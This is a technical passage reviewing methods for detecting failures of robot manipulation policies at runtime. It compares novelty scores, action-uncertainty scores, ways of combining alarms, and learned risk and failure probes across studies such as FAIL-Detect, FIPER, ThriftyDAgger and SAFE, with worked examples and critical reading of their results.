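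How well a detector works also depends on where in the network its features come from. The random noise from which a flow-based VLA generates its actions affects the features near the output. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by computing the features with the same noise sample for every observation. With these features, random network distillation on the VLA π0.5 had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73, where higher is better. When they took features from every stage of action generation with fresh noise, the average fell to 0.49. This difference is much larger than those they found between scoring methods.

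A separate image network, trained on general pictures, can detect differences that the policy's own network misses. Rolland and colleagues use one to compare each patch of the camera image with images from the same stage of the demonstrations, which also locates the anomaly in the image. However, such a network also responds to irrelevant changes, such as a person walking past in the background. When they counted only failures as correct detections on the soldering task, the share of other frames that their detector left unflagged fell by 23 percent. They recovered much of this loss by having a vision-language model assess each anomaly, which required considerably more computation.

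These studies don't compare pixels with embeddings on the same task using the same score. The argument for embeddings is based on arithmetic like that above and on the results of monitors that use them.

### The FAIL-Detect experiment

At the 2025 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Xu and colleagues presented the broadest comparison of these scores. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, calculates a score from the last two observations, the planned actions, or both, and compares it with a threshold that changes over the rollout. They tested nine scores, and the first six in the table require training a network.

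| Score | Input | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | The flow network maps the observation far from the centre of the noise |
| lopO | Observation | The estimated density is low |
| NatPN | Observation | The network has little evidence about which of 64 clusters the observation belongs to |
| DER | Observation and action | The network is unsure about the distribution of actions |
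| Random network distillation | Observation and action | The predictor's output differs from the target's |
| CFM | Observation | The path from observation to noise is curved |
| SPARC | Action | The planned motion is jerky |
| STAC | Action | Successive action chunks disagree |
| PCA with k-means | Observation | The nearest of 64 centres is far away |

The four simulated tasks were Square, moving a can between bins, passing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame from several parts. For each task, Xu and colleagues ran a flow policy 1,000 times under ordinary conditions and 2,000 times with a "camera bump", in which the external camera jumps 10 cm upwards partway through the rollout. The bump lowered the policy's success rate from 98 to 84 percent on the can task and from 77 to 53 percent on the frame task. They also tested a diffusion policy, but because it runs more slowly,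 they used fewer rollouts per task, 125 ordinary and 250 with the bump.

A physical robot with two arms was tested on folding a red towel and cleaning up a spill. Each test used up to 50 rollouts. In some of them, a person pulled the towel away after the first fold, or the towel started crumpled with a blue spatula beside it. The spill task used the green towel described earlier.

The best score in each setting averaged a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the physical robot. These figures are optimistic because an engineer has to choose a score in advance. They are also modest, since a monitor with a balanced accuracy of 75 percent might miss a quarter of the failures and raise an alarm in a quarter of the successes. On Square, where the flow policy fails in 10 percent of ordinary rollouts, three out of four of that monitor's alarms would be false.

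logpZO and random network distillation were the most reliable in simulation. Each ranked among the top three in 12 of 16 comparisons for the flow policy. Xu and colleagues report that logpZO came first in 10, random network distillation in 4 and STAC in 3, which adds up to 17, so there was at least one tie or a miscount. PCA with k-means never came first. The 16 comparisons come from only eight sets of rollouts, each judged by balanced accuracy and by the weighted accuracy whose formula favours the rarer outcome. logpZO did particularly well on weighted accuracy, so its lead depends partly on that measure.

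On the physical robot, the gap between learned and simple scores narrowed. logpZO ranked in the top three in 10 of 12 comparisons, PCA with k-means in 9, and random network distillation in 8. With so few rollouts, this order could easily be due to chance. In one test, the policy folded the crumpled towel in 29 of 50 rollouts. A monitor with a true balanced accuracy of 75 percent would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points on a test of this size.

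logpZO was also quick, in two ways. It had one of the three earliest average detection times in seven of the eight simulated settings. It took 0.04 seconds per step on Square and 0.033 on the hammer task, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which generates 256 action chunks at every step. At 1.45 seconds, the score arrives after many robots have already finished the chunk, and Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the hardware tests for this reason. Their figures don't show that every action-based score is slow, since many need far fewer samples.

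Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes tracked simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, more than the images. This makes one of their more encouraging results, the jump in the score when the nut slips out of the gripper, harder to interpret. The fingers may close further when the nut is gone, which could explain part of the jump. A score based on finger position would not detect a robot firmly gripping the wrong object.

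An engineer can test for this by replacing the image features in successful rollouts with those from a different stage of the task, while keeping the joint and gripper readings the same. If the score hardly changes, the images contribute little to it. Scaling the two groups of features separately, or calculating a separate score for each, may help. Xu and colleagues suggest designing networks that make better use of the images.

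### Choosing a score

The studies disagree about whether learned scores are better than distances, probably because they compare different distances. In FAIL-Detect's simulations, learned scores clearly beat PCA with k-means, which discards directions and replaces the data with 64 points. The Mahalanobis distance keeps every direction, and Seligmann and colleagues found that it did about as well as the learned scores when all three used the same VLA features. They averaged the results over six physical tasks:

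| Score | Area, X-VLA | Area, π0.5 | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.20 | 0.33 | 70 minutes |
| Random network distillation | 0.20 | 0.35 | 153 minutes |
| logpZO | 0.21 | 0.33 | 183 minutes |

The area is under their curve of precision against detection time, so lower is better. They ran the two learned scores with only one random seed on most tasks, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are meaningless. Rolland and colleagues also found that a distance score did better than logpZO, with 70.5 percent against 65.2 on BotFails and 86.7 percent against 82.6 on soldering. But their method also matches image patches and aligns each frame with a stage of the task, so the gain may not come from the distance itself.

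The Mahalanobis distance on the policy's embeddings is a sensible first choice because it requires no additional network and an engineer can trace a high score to the features responsible. It does require the training data, or at least enough successful rollouts to estimate the covariance. When demonstrators solve the task in several ways, the engineer should fit a separate mean and covariance to each, or add a nearest-neighbour score to catch states that fall between them. A learned score is worth the extra training if it does better on the engineer's own rollouts by more than the variation between seeds.

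That comparison should include some failures, even if the score is fitted only to successes. If the policy has rarely failed, the engineer can cause failures by moving the camera, changing the objects or disturbing the robot, then check whether the score separates them from successes under the same altered conditions. Comparing them with successes under ordinary conditions would only show that the score detects the alteration.

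Results from one policy may not carry over to another. Seligmann and colleagues' Mahalanobis score, with thresholds set from 20 successful rollouts, detected 96 percent of X-VLA's failures on the drawer task but only 1 percent of π0.5's failures on a kitchen task. They warn that one outlier among the 20 rollouts can raise the threshold enough to cause such misses. On the kitchen task, the score also varied widely with the choice of noise sample, so an engineer should test several samples before choosing one. The score can also miss failures in which the policy stops confidently or ignores its instruction while its features still resemble the training data.

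## Scoring how uncertain the policy's actions are

A policy's actions sometimes give warning of a failure when its features don't. Action-based scores measure how much the policy's possible actions differ, either from one another at a single moment or from the plan made a moment earlier. These scores can detect a failure only if the policy becomes erratic first.

### Disagreement in an ensemble

An early way to measure this was to train an ensemble, several copies of the policy that learn separately from the same task. The copies tend to agree where demonstrations are plentiful and diverge where they are sparse. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, called this disagreement "doubt" and defined it, for an observation o, as

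d(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂,

where C is the covariance matrix of the copies' outputs. The diagonal of C contains the variance of each output. Their policy drove a car, so doubt was high when the copies disagreed about steering angle or speed.

EnsembleDAgger had used a similar score but had no method for choosing the threshold. Kelly and colleagues recorded the policy's uncertainty score each time the human driver supervising training took control. They set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these scores, which came from policies close to the final one.

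They then started the trained policy from many positions on a simulated two-lane road with stationary cars. From states in the "permitted" region, where doubt was below the threshold, it had 0.6 collisions per kilometre. From the other states it had 7.5, about 12 times as many, and it left the road 20 times as often. The starting positions came from a strip 12 metres wide, but the road was only 6 metres wide, so some starts were apparently off the road already. That would make the two groups easier to separate. Kelly and colleagues proposed using doubt to hand control to a more cautious driving program but didn't test it as an alarm, so their results don't include a missed-risk rate.

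Running several copies of a VLA with billions of parameters is rarely practical. Comparing samples from a single diffusion or flow policy takes less compute, because each new sample of starting noise produces another action chunk. But while copies disagree mainly because data are scarce, samples from one policy also differ because demonstrators performed the task in different ways.

### When several actions are equally good

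In the earlier post example, half the demonstrations pass 4 cm to the left and half 4 cm to the right. Suppose a policy generates 32 chunks from one observation, each with a planned sideways position for the moment the gripper reaches the post. An engineer could measure the spread of these positions by their variance or by their entropy,

E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of samples in bin c. Entropy is zero when all the samples fall in one bin, and it rises as they spread over more bins. The table uses bins 1 cm wide.

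| Planned positions of the 32 samples | Variance (cm²) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All at 4 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 16 at −4 cm and 16 at 4 cm | 16 | 1 |
| Spread evenly from −4 to 4 cm | 5.7 | 3 |
| All at 0 cm, into the post | 0 | 0 |

Variance is highest for the policy that has correctly learned both routes, almost three times as high as for the policy with no clear route. Entropy correctly ranks the policy with no clear route as more uncertain, because it depends on how many bins the samples occupy, not how far apart they are. Both measures are zero for the collision.

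An ensemble can also fail here if each copy outputs a single action and learns by minimising squared error. The output with the lowest error is the average of left and right, which steers into the post. The copies would then agree on that action, so the uncertainty score would be low.

### Action-chunk entropy

In FIPER, Römer and colleagues extend entropy to whole chunks. At each policy step, the policy generates a batch of chunks, between 30 and 256 in their experiments. FIPER converts these to gripper positions and divides space into cells, whose size is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in the calibration data. It calculates the entropy separately for each of the H future steps in the chunk and adds up the results:

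s = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_H.

Treating the steps separately keeps the number of samples needed manageable. Eight bins in each of three directions make 512 cells for one step, but a chunk of 16 steps has 512¹⁶ possible combinations of cells, far too many to estimate their probabilities from a few dozen samples. However, the score ignores how the steps in a chunk depend on each other. A batch in which every chunk zigzags between the two sides of the post could have the same entropy as one in which half the chunks keep left and half keep right.

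The score also depends on the cell size. With 32 samples, entropy reaches its maximum of 5 bits per step when every sample has its own cell. If the cells are too large, all the samples share one and the score is zero. When Seligmann and colleagues tested this score on physical tasks, they used cells 50 times narrower for X-VLA than for π0.5, relative to the action range. X-VLA's samples evidently lie much closer together, so an engineer who changes the policy should choose the cell size again.

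Römer and colleagues point out that when demonstrations vary a lot, entropy is high even in successful runs. This raises the threshold, so the monitor may miss more failures.

### Comparing successive chunks

Most policies plan a chunk of actions, then replan before the robot has executed all of them. If a chunk contains h actions and the robot executes k of them, the remaining h − k cover the same time steps as the start of the next chunk. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap in STAC. They reason that a policy may plan to pass an obstacle on either side but shouldn't keep switching between the two.

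STAC takes a batch of chunks at one policy step and another batch at the next, and keeps only the overlapping parts. It then calculates a statistical distance between the two batches. One option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 mean k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from the first batch, y and y′ from the second, and k is a similarity between 0 and 1. The score is the running total of these distances, with a threshold set from successful runs. Agia and colleagues chose a total so that slight but constant jitter would eventually trigger an alarm.

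Because the score compares batches, two samples that pass the post on opposite sides don't by themselves count as a change of plan. But the score still rises when the policy commits to a side, even though nothing has gone wrong. While the gripper is far from the post, half the samples pass left and half pass right. Once it has moved to the right, they all pass right. If similarity is 1 for the same side and 0 for opposite sides, then MMD² = 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, a quarter of its maximum.

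Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's poor results on their three simulated tasks to this effect, because the policy often has several good options in those tasks. STAC detected 9, 35 and 49 percent of the failures, while entropy detected 76, 84 and 99 percent. These detection rates overstate entropy's advantage, because it also raised false alarms in 39 to 57 percent of the successful rollouts, compared with 4 to 14 percent for STAC. Entropy's balanced accuracy was 17 and 7 percentage points higher than STAC's on two of the tasks and tied with it on the third.

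The consistency check in VLA-FAIL, the monitor by Seligmann and colleagues, requires no extra samples. It compares the unexecuted part of the last chunk with the start of the new one, both of which the policy has already generated:

ŝ = (1/D) Σ_d (1/v_d) · meanᵢ |a_old(i, d) − a_new(i, d)|.

Here i indexes the overlapping actions and d indexes the D = 3 directions in space. The divisor v_d is the range of positions that the new plan covers in direction d during the overlap. It has a small minimum value so that a robot at rest doesn't produce huge scores. Dividing by v_d gives a mismatch more weight during slow, precise movements. A mismatch of 5 mm contributes 0.05 if the plan covers 10 cm and 0.5 if it covers 1 cm.

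Seligmann and colleagues then smooth the score:

s_t = 0.9 s_{t−1} + 0.1 ŝ_t.

A single change of plan therefore adds only a tenth of its size to the score, and a lasting disagreement takes about seven chunks to reach half its full effect. The smoothing prevents some false alarms but delays real ones. Part of the paper's appendix gives the smoothing factor as 0.1 instead of 0.9, apparently meaning the weight on the new value, so the equation is the better guide for reimplementing the check.

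When a policy commits to the right-hand side, the check measures little disagreement as long as the previous chunk also went right. Seligmann and colleagues suggest this is why their check did better than STAC on nearly all their physical tasks. With X-VLA, STAC's calibrated threshold detected no failures on five of the six tasks. Yet on LIBERO-Plus, a large simulated benchmark, STAC separated X-VLA's failures from its successes almost perfectly, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00 compared with 0.96 for the check. With π0.5 on the same benchmark, STAC scored 0.45 and the check 0.75. These results are too inconsistent to show which score an engineer should use on a new policy.

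The check needs less computation than STAC or entropy, which is a clearer reason to try it first. Even with only 32 samples, STAC and entropy were too slow to run live on these VLAs, so Seligmann and colleagues calculated them afterwards from recordings. However, the check needs overlapping chunks, so it doesn't work if the robot finishes each chunk before planning the next.

### FIPER's two scores

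FIPER, which Römer and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, combines action-chunk entropy with a novelty score, random network distillation on the policy's embeddings. As noted earlier, it raises an alarm only when the windowed sums of both scores are too high. Each sum covers the last w policy steps:

η(t) = s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − w + 1).

The windows reduce the effect of brief oddities and let the two scores peak at slightly different times. Without them, the monitors flagged most successful rollouts. When Römer and colleagues instead summed STAC's scores over the whole rollout, accuracy improved but alarms came much later.

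The best window lengths for FIPER were 25 and 50 policy steps. The longest rollout on the chair task below lasted 22 steps, so neither window ever dropped an old score and FIPER in effect kept a running total. Römer and colleagues used the test results to choose the window lengths and threshold type for both FIPER and its competitors, so all of their figures are somewhat optimistic.

FIPER was tested on five tasks, the first three in simulation. In each task, at least half of the test rollouts had changed objects or starting positions. The table compares FIPER with its entropy score alone.

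| Task | Test rollouts | Missed, FIPER | False alarms, FIPER | Missed, entropy | False alarms, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks into boxes | 400 | 25% | 43% | 24% | 46% |
| Placing a block in a target area | 800 | 16% | 38% | 16% | 39% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into position | 300 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 20 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 36% |
| Pushing a chair under a table | 20 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 40% |

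Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER detected 91 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 percent of successes. Its balanced accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 69 percent for logpZO and 68 percent for STAC. These averages give a task with 20 rollouts as much weight as one with 800. On the simulated tasks alone, FIPER detected 86 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 46 percent of successes.

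Adding the novelty score made almost no difference in simulation. Entropy alone had an average balanced accuracy of 74 percent, and FIPER, which adds the novelty score, was 4 points higher. Nearly all of that gain came from the two physical tasks, where it amounts to about five successful rollouts that no longer triggered an alarm. This is weak evidence that the novelty score is worth adding, but the gain on the chair task is large enough to justify a bigger test.

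### Requiring both scores or either one

FIPER uses a logical AND, raising an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. The alternative is OR, which raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. With the thresholds fixed, AND misses at least as many failures as the less sensitive score does alone. OR raises at least as many false alarms as the score that produces more of them, and possibly as many as both combined.

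Römer and colleagues tried each rule with three types of threshold. One is constant throughout the rollout, and the other two vary with time. The per-step threshold is set separately for each step, while the band is wide enough that most successful rollouts should stay below it from start to finish. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum rollout length, averaged over detected failures only.

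| Rule | Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Per-step | 9% | 35% | 0.30 |
| AND | Constant | 41% | 13% | 0.45 |
| AND | Band | 28% | 16% | 0.47 |
| OR | Per-step | 0% | 95% | 0.02 |
| OR | Constant | 7% | 57% | 0.20 |
| OR | Band | 2% | 82% | 0.08 |

With the per-step threshold, switching from OR to AND cut false alarms from 95 to 35 percent of successes, and the monitor still detected 91 percent of failures. But nobody would deploy an OR monitor that flags almost every success, so a fairer comparison is AND with the per-step threshold against OR with the constant threshold. In that comparison, OR detected 2 more of every 100 failures and warned earlier by a tenth of the maximum rollout length, but it raised 22 more false alarms per 100 successes.

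OR suits a robot that could injure someone or break something expensive, if stopping it is safe and causes little disruption. AND suits a robot whose failures are mostly minor and whose alarms a person has to check. Römer and colleagues give the example of logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless but every false alarm takes up a worker's time.

The choice between AND and OR also depends on whether the two scores respond to the same failures, because AND detects only failures that raise both scores. VLA-FAIL uses OR to combine its consistency check with the Mahalanobis distance on the policy's features. On the kitchen task, the Mahalanobis score detected only 1 percent of π0.5's failures, while the consistency check and the combination each detected 89 percent. An AND rule with the same thresholds could have detected at most 1 percent. On X-VLA's drawer task, where the Mahalanobis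 score did well, the consistency check detected only 40 percent of failures.

Combining scores with OR increases false alarms here too. On the drawer task with π0.5, the Mahalanobis score raised false alarms in 12 percent of successes, the consistency check in 25 percent, and the combination in 33 percent. Combining two scores also doesn't guarantee good detection. On the Mixer task, VLA-FAIL detected 33 percent of π0.5's failures and action-chunk entropy detected 77 percent, both with almost no false alarms. Entropy is therefore still worth testing if the computer can generate the extra samples in time.

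Before choosing a rule for combining the two scores, an engineer should list which scores detect each failure in a set of trial rollouts. If most failures raise both scores, an AND rule with sensitive thresholds is reasonable. If each score detects failures that the other misses, an OR rule with stricter thresholds is better.

### Confidently and consistently wrong

When all 32 samples lead into the post, their entropy is zero. If the next batch leads there too, STAC and the consistency check also detect nothing unusual. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the score is no higher than in a good run.

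Agia and colleagues describe several failures of this kind. A policy may place an object in the wrong location without hesitation, produce nearly constant outputs so that the robot stalls, or drift steadily off course. They class these separately as failures that STAC cannot detect. Their full monitor, Sentinel, adds a vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing.

A novelty score detects some of these failures when the robot is in an unfamiliar state. Seligmann and colleagues found that their Mahalanobis score tended to do better than the consistency check when a policy endlessly repeated a failed movement or fell back on a default movement unrelated to the scene. An OR rule keeps this benefit, but FIPER's AND rule loses it because low entropy prevents an alarm no matter how novel the observation is. Neither rule helps when the robot smoothly picks up the wrong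 object from a familiar table.

An engineer can estimate the size of this blind spot by comparing the highest action score in each failure that the monitor missed with the highest scores in successful rollouts under the same conditions. If the failure's score is no higher than that of a typical success, any single threshold that catches the failure would also flag about half of the successes.

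## Learning risk from outcomes

Scores based only on successful runs can miss mistakes that a policy makes confidently in a familiar scene. Once engineers have recorded some failures, they can train a network to predict from the current state how the rollout will end. This prediction can serve as a risk score that detects failures beginning in familiar states, but it is often much less accurate on tasks outside its training data.

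### The chance of reaching the goal

Hoque and colleagues use a score of this kind in ThriftyDAgger, which requests human help when a state is either novel or risky. They train a network to estimate

Q(s, a) = E[γᴷ],

where the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and K is the number of steps until it reaches the goal. If it never does, γᴷ counts as zero. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so Q is close to the probability of success, with a small deduction for distance from the goal. The risk is then

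risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where a is the action that the policy chooses in s.

At the goal, K is 0 and Q is 1. In any other state, K is one more than it will be after the next step, so

Q(s, a) = γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The network trains on recorded transitions until the two sides roughly agree, which passes information about success backwards from the goal one step at a time.

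Suppose a robot has to thread a ring over a cylinder, and each stage of the task takes 20 steps. If the robot drops the ring or knocks it out of reach, it can't recover the ring.

| State | What happens next | Chance of success | Risk, γ = 0.9999 | Risk, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the ring | Grasps it (90%) or knocks it out of reach (10%) | 0.765 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Ring above the cylinder | Threads it (80%) or wedges it (20%) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
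| Ring wedged against the cylinder | Frees and threads it (25%) or drops it (75%) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The chances of success, calculated from the bottom up, are 0.25 for the wedged ring, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 above the cylinder, and 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 at the start. With γ = 0.9999, the value in the paper, risk is almost exactly the chance of failure. With γ = 0.99, risk also depends heavily on distance from the goal. Even a policy that never fails would have a risk of 0.83 at 175 steps from the goal, so γ should be very close to 1 for long tasks.

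The threading stage is the bottleneck, yet the risk there is lower than at the start because the robot has already completed the grasp. A correct risk score rises when something goes wrong, such as the ring wedging, or when the state shows that this attempt is worse than usual, such as a ring held a few millimetres off centre. It doesn't rise on average as the robot approaches a difficulty it faces in every rollout. A cutoff of 0.25 flags only wedged rings, but lowering it to 0.20 flags every rollout at its first step.

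A dropped ring should have a Q of 0, but the training rule never supplies 0 as a target. For a robot stuck in one place, the rule requires only that Q = 0.9999Q. The only solution is 0, but each target is just 0.01 percent lower than the current estimate, so the network may take a long time to reach 0. If the engineer knows that a rollout failed, it is better to set the target for its last step to 0.

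### A budget of interventions

ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by how much the actions of five copies of the policy vary. It requests help if either novelty or risk is too high, because a risk estimate is reliable only near the states the network was trained on. The person hands back control once the policy's proposed action is close to their own and the risk is below its median.

The operator chooses a budget for requests, such as 1 percent of time steps, and the novelty and risk thresholds are each set so that 1 percent of previously visited states exceed them. Together, the two scores can therefore trigger up to twice the budgeted number of requests. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests in 1.15 percent of steps and risk in 0.79 percent.

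This method limits the operator's workload but doesn't control how often it misses dangerous states. It would still call the operator in the riskiest 1 percent of states if the policy almost never failed. With a very poor policy, it would call about as often, even if far more of the states were dangerous.

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with other methods in two simulated tasks, threading a ring and stacking blocks. The table shows how often each trained policy succeeded alone. For the ring task, it also shows how often the policy succeeded when it could still request help or, with HG-DAgger, when a person could take over. The last column excludes the 30 demonstrations that every method started with.

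| Training method | Ring, alone | Ring, with help | Blocks, alone | Human actions added in ring training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 3/100 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 40/100 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 56/100 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 52/100 | 4,153 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 8/100 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 31/100 | 936 |

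ThriftyDAgger trained the best ring policy, but it collected more than four times as many human actions as the version without risk, so some of its advantage could come from having more data. Both versions made a similar number of requests, so the extra actions came from longer interventions.

The "with help" column is the most useful for judging a monitor, since it shows whether requests came in time to save the rollout. Using risk alone, the robot made 12 requests in 20 rollouts and failed 8 times. Using novelty alone, it made 30 requests and failed twice. This is weak evidence, because each version had its own trained policy and 20 rollouts are few, but it suggests that novelty detected most of the failures and that the learned risk score would have missed many by itself.

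In a physical test, a surgical robot threaded a cable around four pegs using camera images. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, which is too small a difference to mean much. Both succeeded in all 15 with help.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. For methods in which the robots request help, the participants also played a card-matching game between requests.

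| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | No game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

Participants found SafeDAgger frustrating because it kept requesting help in very similar states. The study used the threshold that SafeDAgger's developers recommend, at which it classifies about 20 percent of states as unsafe. The study shows that fewer, longer interventions can improve both the robots' work and the person's. It didn't test ThriftyDAgger without the risk score, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from estimating risk.

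### Probes on a VLA's embeddings

A VLA already computes an embedding at every policy step, so an engineer can train a small network, called a probe, to predict failure from it. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains probes on rollouts from several tasks and tests them on unseen tasks. It labels each rollout only as a success or a failure, and counts every step of a failed rollout as a failure.

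They tested two probes. SAFE-LSTM uses a network with a memory of earlier steps and outputs a score between 0 and 1. SAFE-MLP gives each step its own output, p, between 0 and 1, and adds these up as the rollout proceeds:

s_t = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t.

For a failed rollout of T steps, training minimises the sum of t − s_t over all steps. Since p₁ appears in every s_t and p_T only in the last, this sum equals

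T(1 − p₁) + (T − 1)(1 − p₂) + … + 1(1 − p_T).

In a 100-step failure, the first step has 100 times the weight of the last, although the robot has often done nothing wrong that early.

In the LIBERO simulator, failed rollouts run to the time limit, so elapsed time alone would be enough to identify them all. Gu and colleagues removed this clue by cutting all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one. They report the area under the ROC curve, where 50 percent is chance, averaged over four combinations of VLA and simulator.

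| Score | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-LSTM | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| SAFE-MLP | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.5% |
| logpZO | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| Random network distillation | 74.6% | 66.0% |

Gu and colleagues gave the last four methods failed rollouts as well as successful ones, and scored each embedding by its distance from past successes minus its distance from past failures, so these are not pure novelty scores. The table therefore compares ways of using failure data and doesn't show how much failure data adds. The probes were hardly better than a nearest-neighbour search on seen tasks, but they lost less accuracy on new tasks.

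This may be partly because each simulated policy tended to fail in one characteristic way. When the VLA π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. Embeddings from failures on different tasks formed a single cluster, which Gu and colleagues call a "failure zone". Another VLA, OpenVLA, more often froze or shook in place. Its failures formed many small clusters, but the probes still reached 72 to 73 percent on unseen tasks.

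Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures on a physical arm for each of 13 tasks. No method exceeded 64 percent on unseen tasks, which they suggest is because these tasks were more diverse and their failures had less in common. This result is a more realistic warning for engineers with physical robots than the simulated averages, though it comes from only one policy and one arm.

### Which steps to label as failure

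If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the right label for the steps before the drop isn't obvious. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that these steps are mostly normal, so labelling them as failure adds noise. Podolinsky and colleagues take almost the opposite view in their work on VLA-TuG. They label every step up to the onset of failure as failure and discard the later steps, because a probe trained on steps after the drop learns to recognise failures that have already happened.

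Park and colleagues label each rollout only as a success or a failure. Their first training term compares a failed rollout with a successful one and requires the failed rollout's highest score to exceed the successful one's by a margin. The second takes the sharpest rise in the failed rollout's score as the onset of failure and requires the average score from then on to be higher than the average before.

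Suppose the scores in a failure are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the highest score in a success is 0.3. With a margin of 1, the first term is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, so training pushes the two peaks, 0.9 and 0.3, further apart. The sharpest rise in the failure is from 0.2 to 0.8. The average score is 0.13 before the rise and 0.85 after it. This gap of 0.72 exceeds the second margin of 0.5, so the second term is zero.

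On unseen LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA, this probe reached 83 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 78 percent for SAFE-MLP and 69 percent for SAFE-LSTM. When Park and colleagues kept the same network but gave every step the rollout's label, balanced accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. An alarm at any step counts in these figures, so they don't show whether the robot could have avoided the failure.

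Podolinsky and colleagues measured early detection with the area under the curve introduced earlier. They trained the same probe with four kinds of labels and tested it on unseen tasks in LIBERO-X. The "new combination" column shows results for held-out combinations of familiar elements, such as a skill and a type of object. The "new skill" column shows results when an entire skill, such as pushing a button, was held out.

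| Steps labelled as failure | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to onset, later steps discarded | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| The last 2.4 seconds before onset, later steps discarded | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Every step of the failed rollout | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| From 2.4 seconds before onset to the end | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

The first option also has a good theoretical basis. If 100 rollouts pass through the same state and 15 later fail, a network trained with the usual classification loss should output 0.15 there. This is the state's risk of failure, and the same number that ThriftyDAgger's method gives for the ring above the cylinder. The labels on the steps before a failure are therefore noise only if the aim is to locate the mistake. But Podolinsky and colleagues weight failures and successes to balance them, so an engineer shouldn't read their score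 as a probability.

A network trained on labels after the onset of failure may learn little about the steps before it. A typical wrong-object failure in LIBERO-X has about ten times as many steps after onset as before, and the network can reduce its loss most by recognising those later, easier steps. The later labels are correct, since the risk is high once the robot has failed, and they would do no harm to a network with unlimited data and capacity.

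The benefit also depends on the kind of failure. A robot that is going to pick up the wrong object may head towards it from the start, and 37 percent of the LIBERO-X failures were of this kind. A sudden slip may come without any sign. On a smaller LIBERO benchmark with π0.5, the differences between labels were within the variation across test splits. Labels up to onset are a good starting point for preventing failures, while the method of Park and colleagues suits a monitor that must stop failed runs quickly and has no onset labels.

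### Early detection on new tasks

VLA-TuG averages a VLA's internal features separately for each of two cameras and for the instruction, then passes the averages to a small network with memory. It adds 0.12 milliseconds per policy step on a graphics card and trains in about 7 seconds. Podolinsky and colleagues tested it on two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T. The table gives the area for early detection, first on held-out rollouts of seen tasks and then on unseen tasks.

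| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 → 47.9 | 75.5 → 34.9 | 85.7 → 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 → 47.4 | 74.1 → 51.2 | 70.7 → 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
| Physical robot | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 | 43.0 → 19.6 |

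An area of 39.0 means that the monitor detected 39 percent of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A monitor that raised alarms at the start of randomly chosen rollouts would score 20. On new skills, VLA-TuG was therefore clearly better than chance, and the Mahalanobis score was useless. On an unseen task with the physical robot, no method was much better than chance.

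The Mahalanobis score did best of the three on seen tasks in three of the six tests, but it fell sharply on unseen tasks, from 85.7 to 40.2 in the first row. As in SAFE's tests, the score compares an embedding's distance to successes with its distance to failures. An embedding from a new task may be far from both groups, in which case the difference between the two distances is a poor measure of risk. These results don't show how a Mahalanobis score fitted only to successes would have done.

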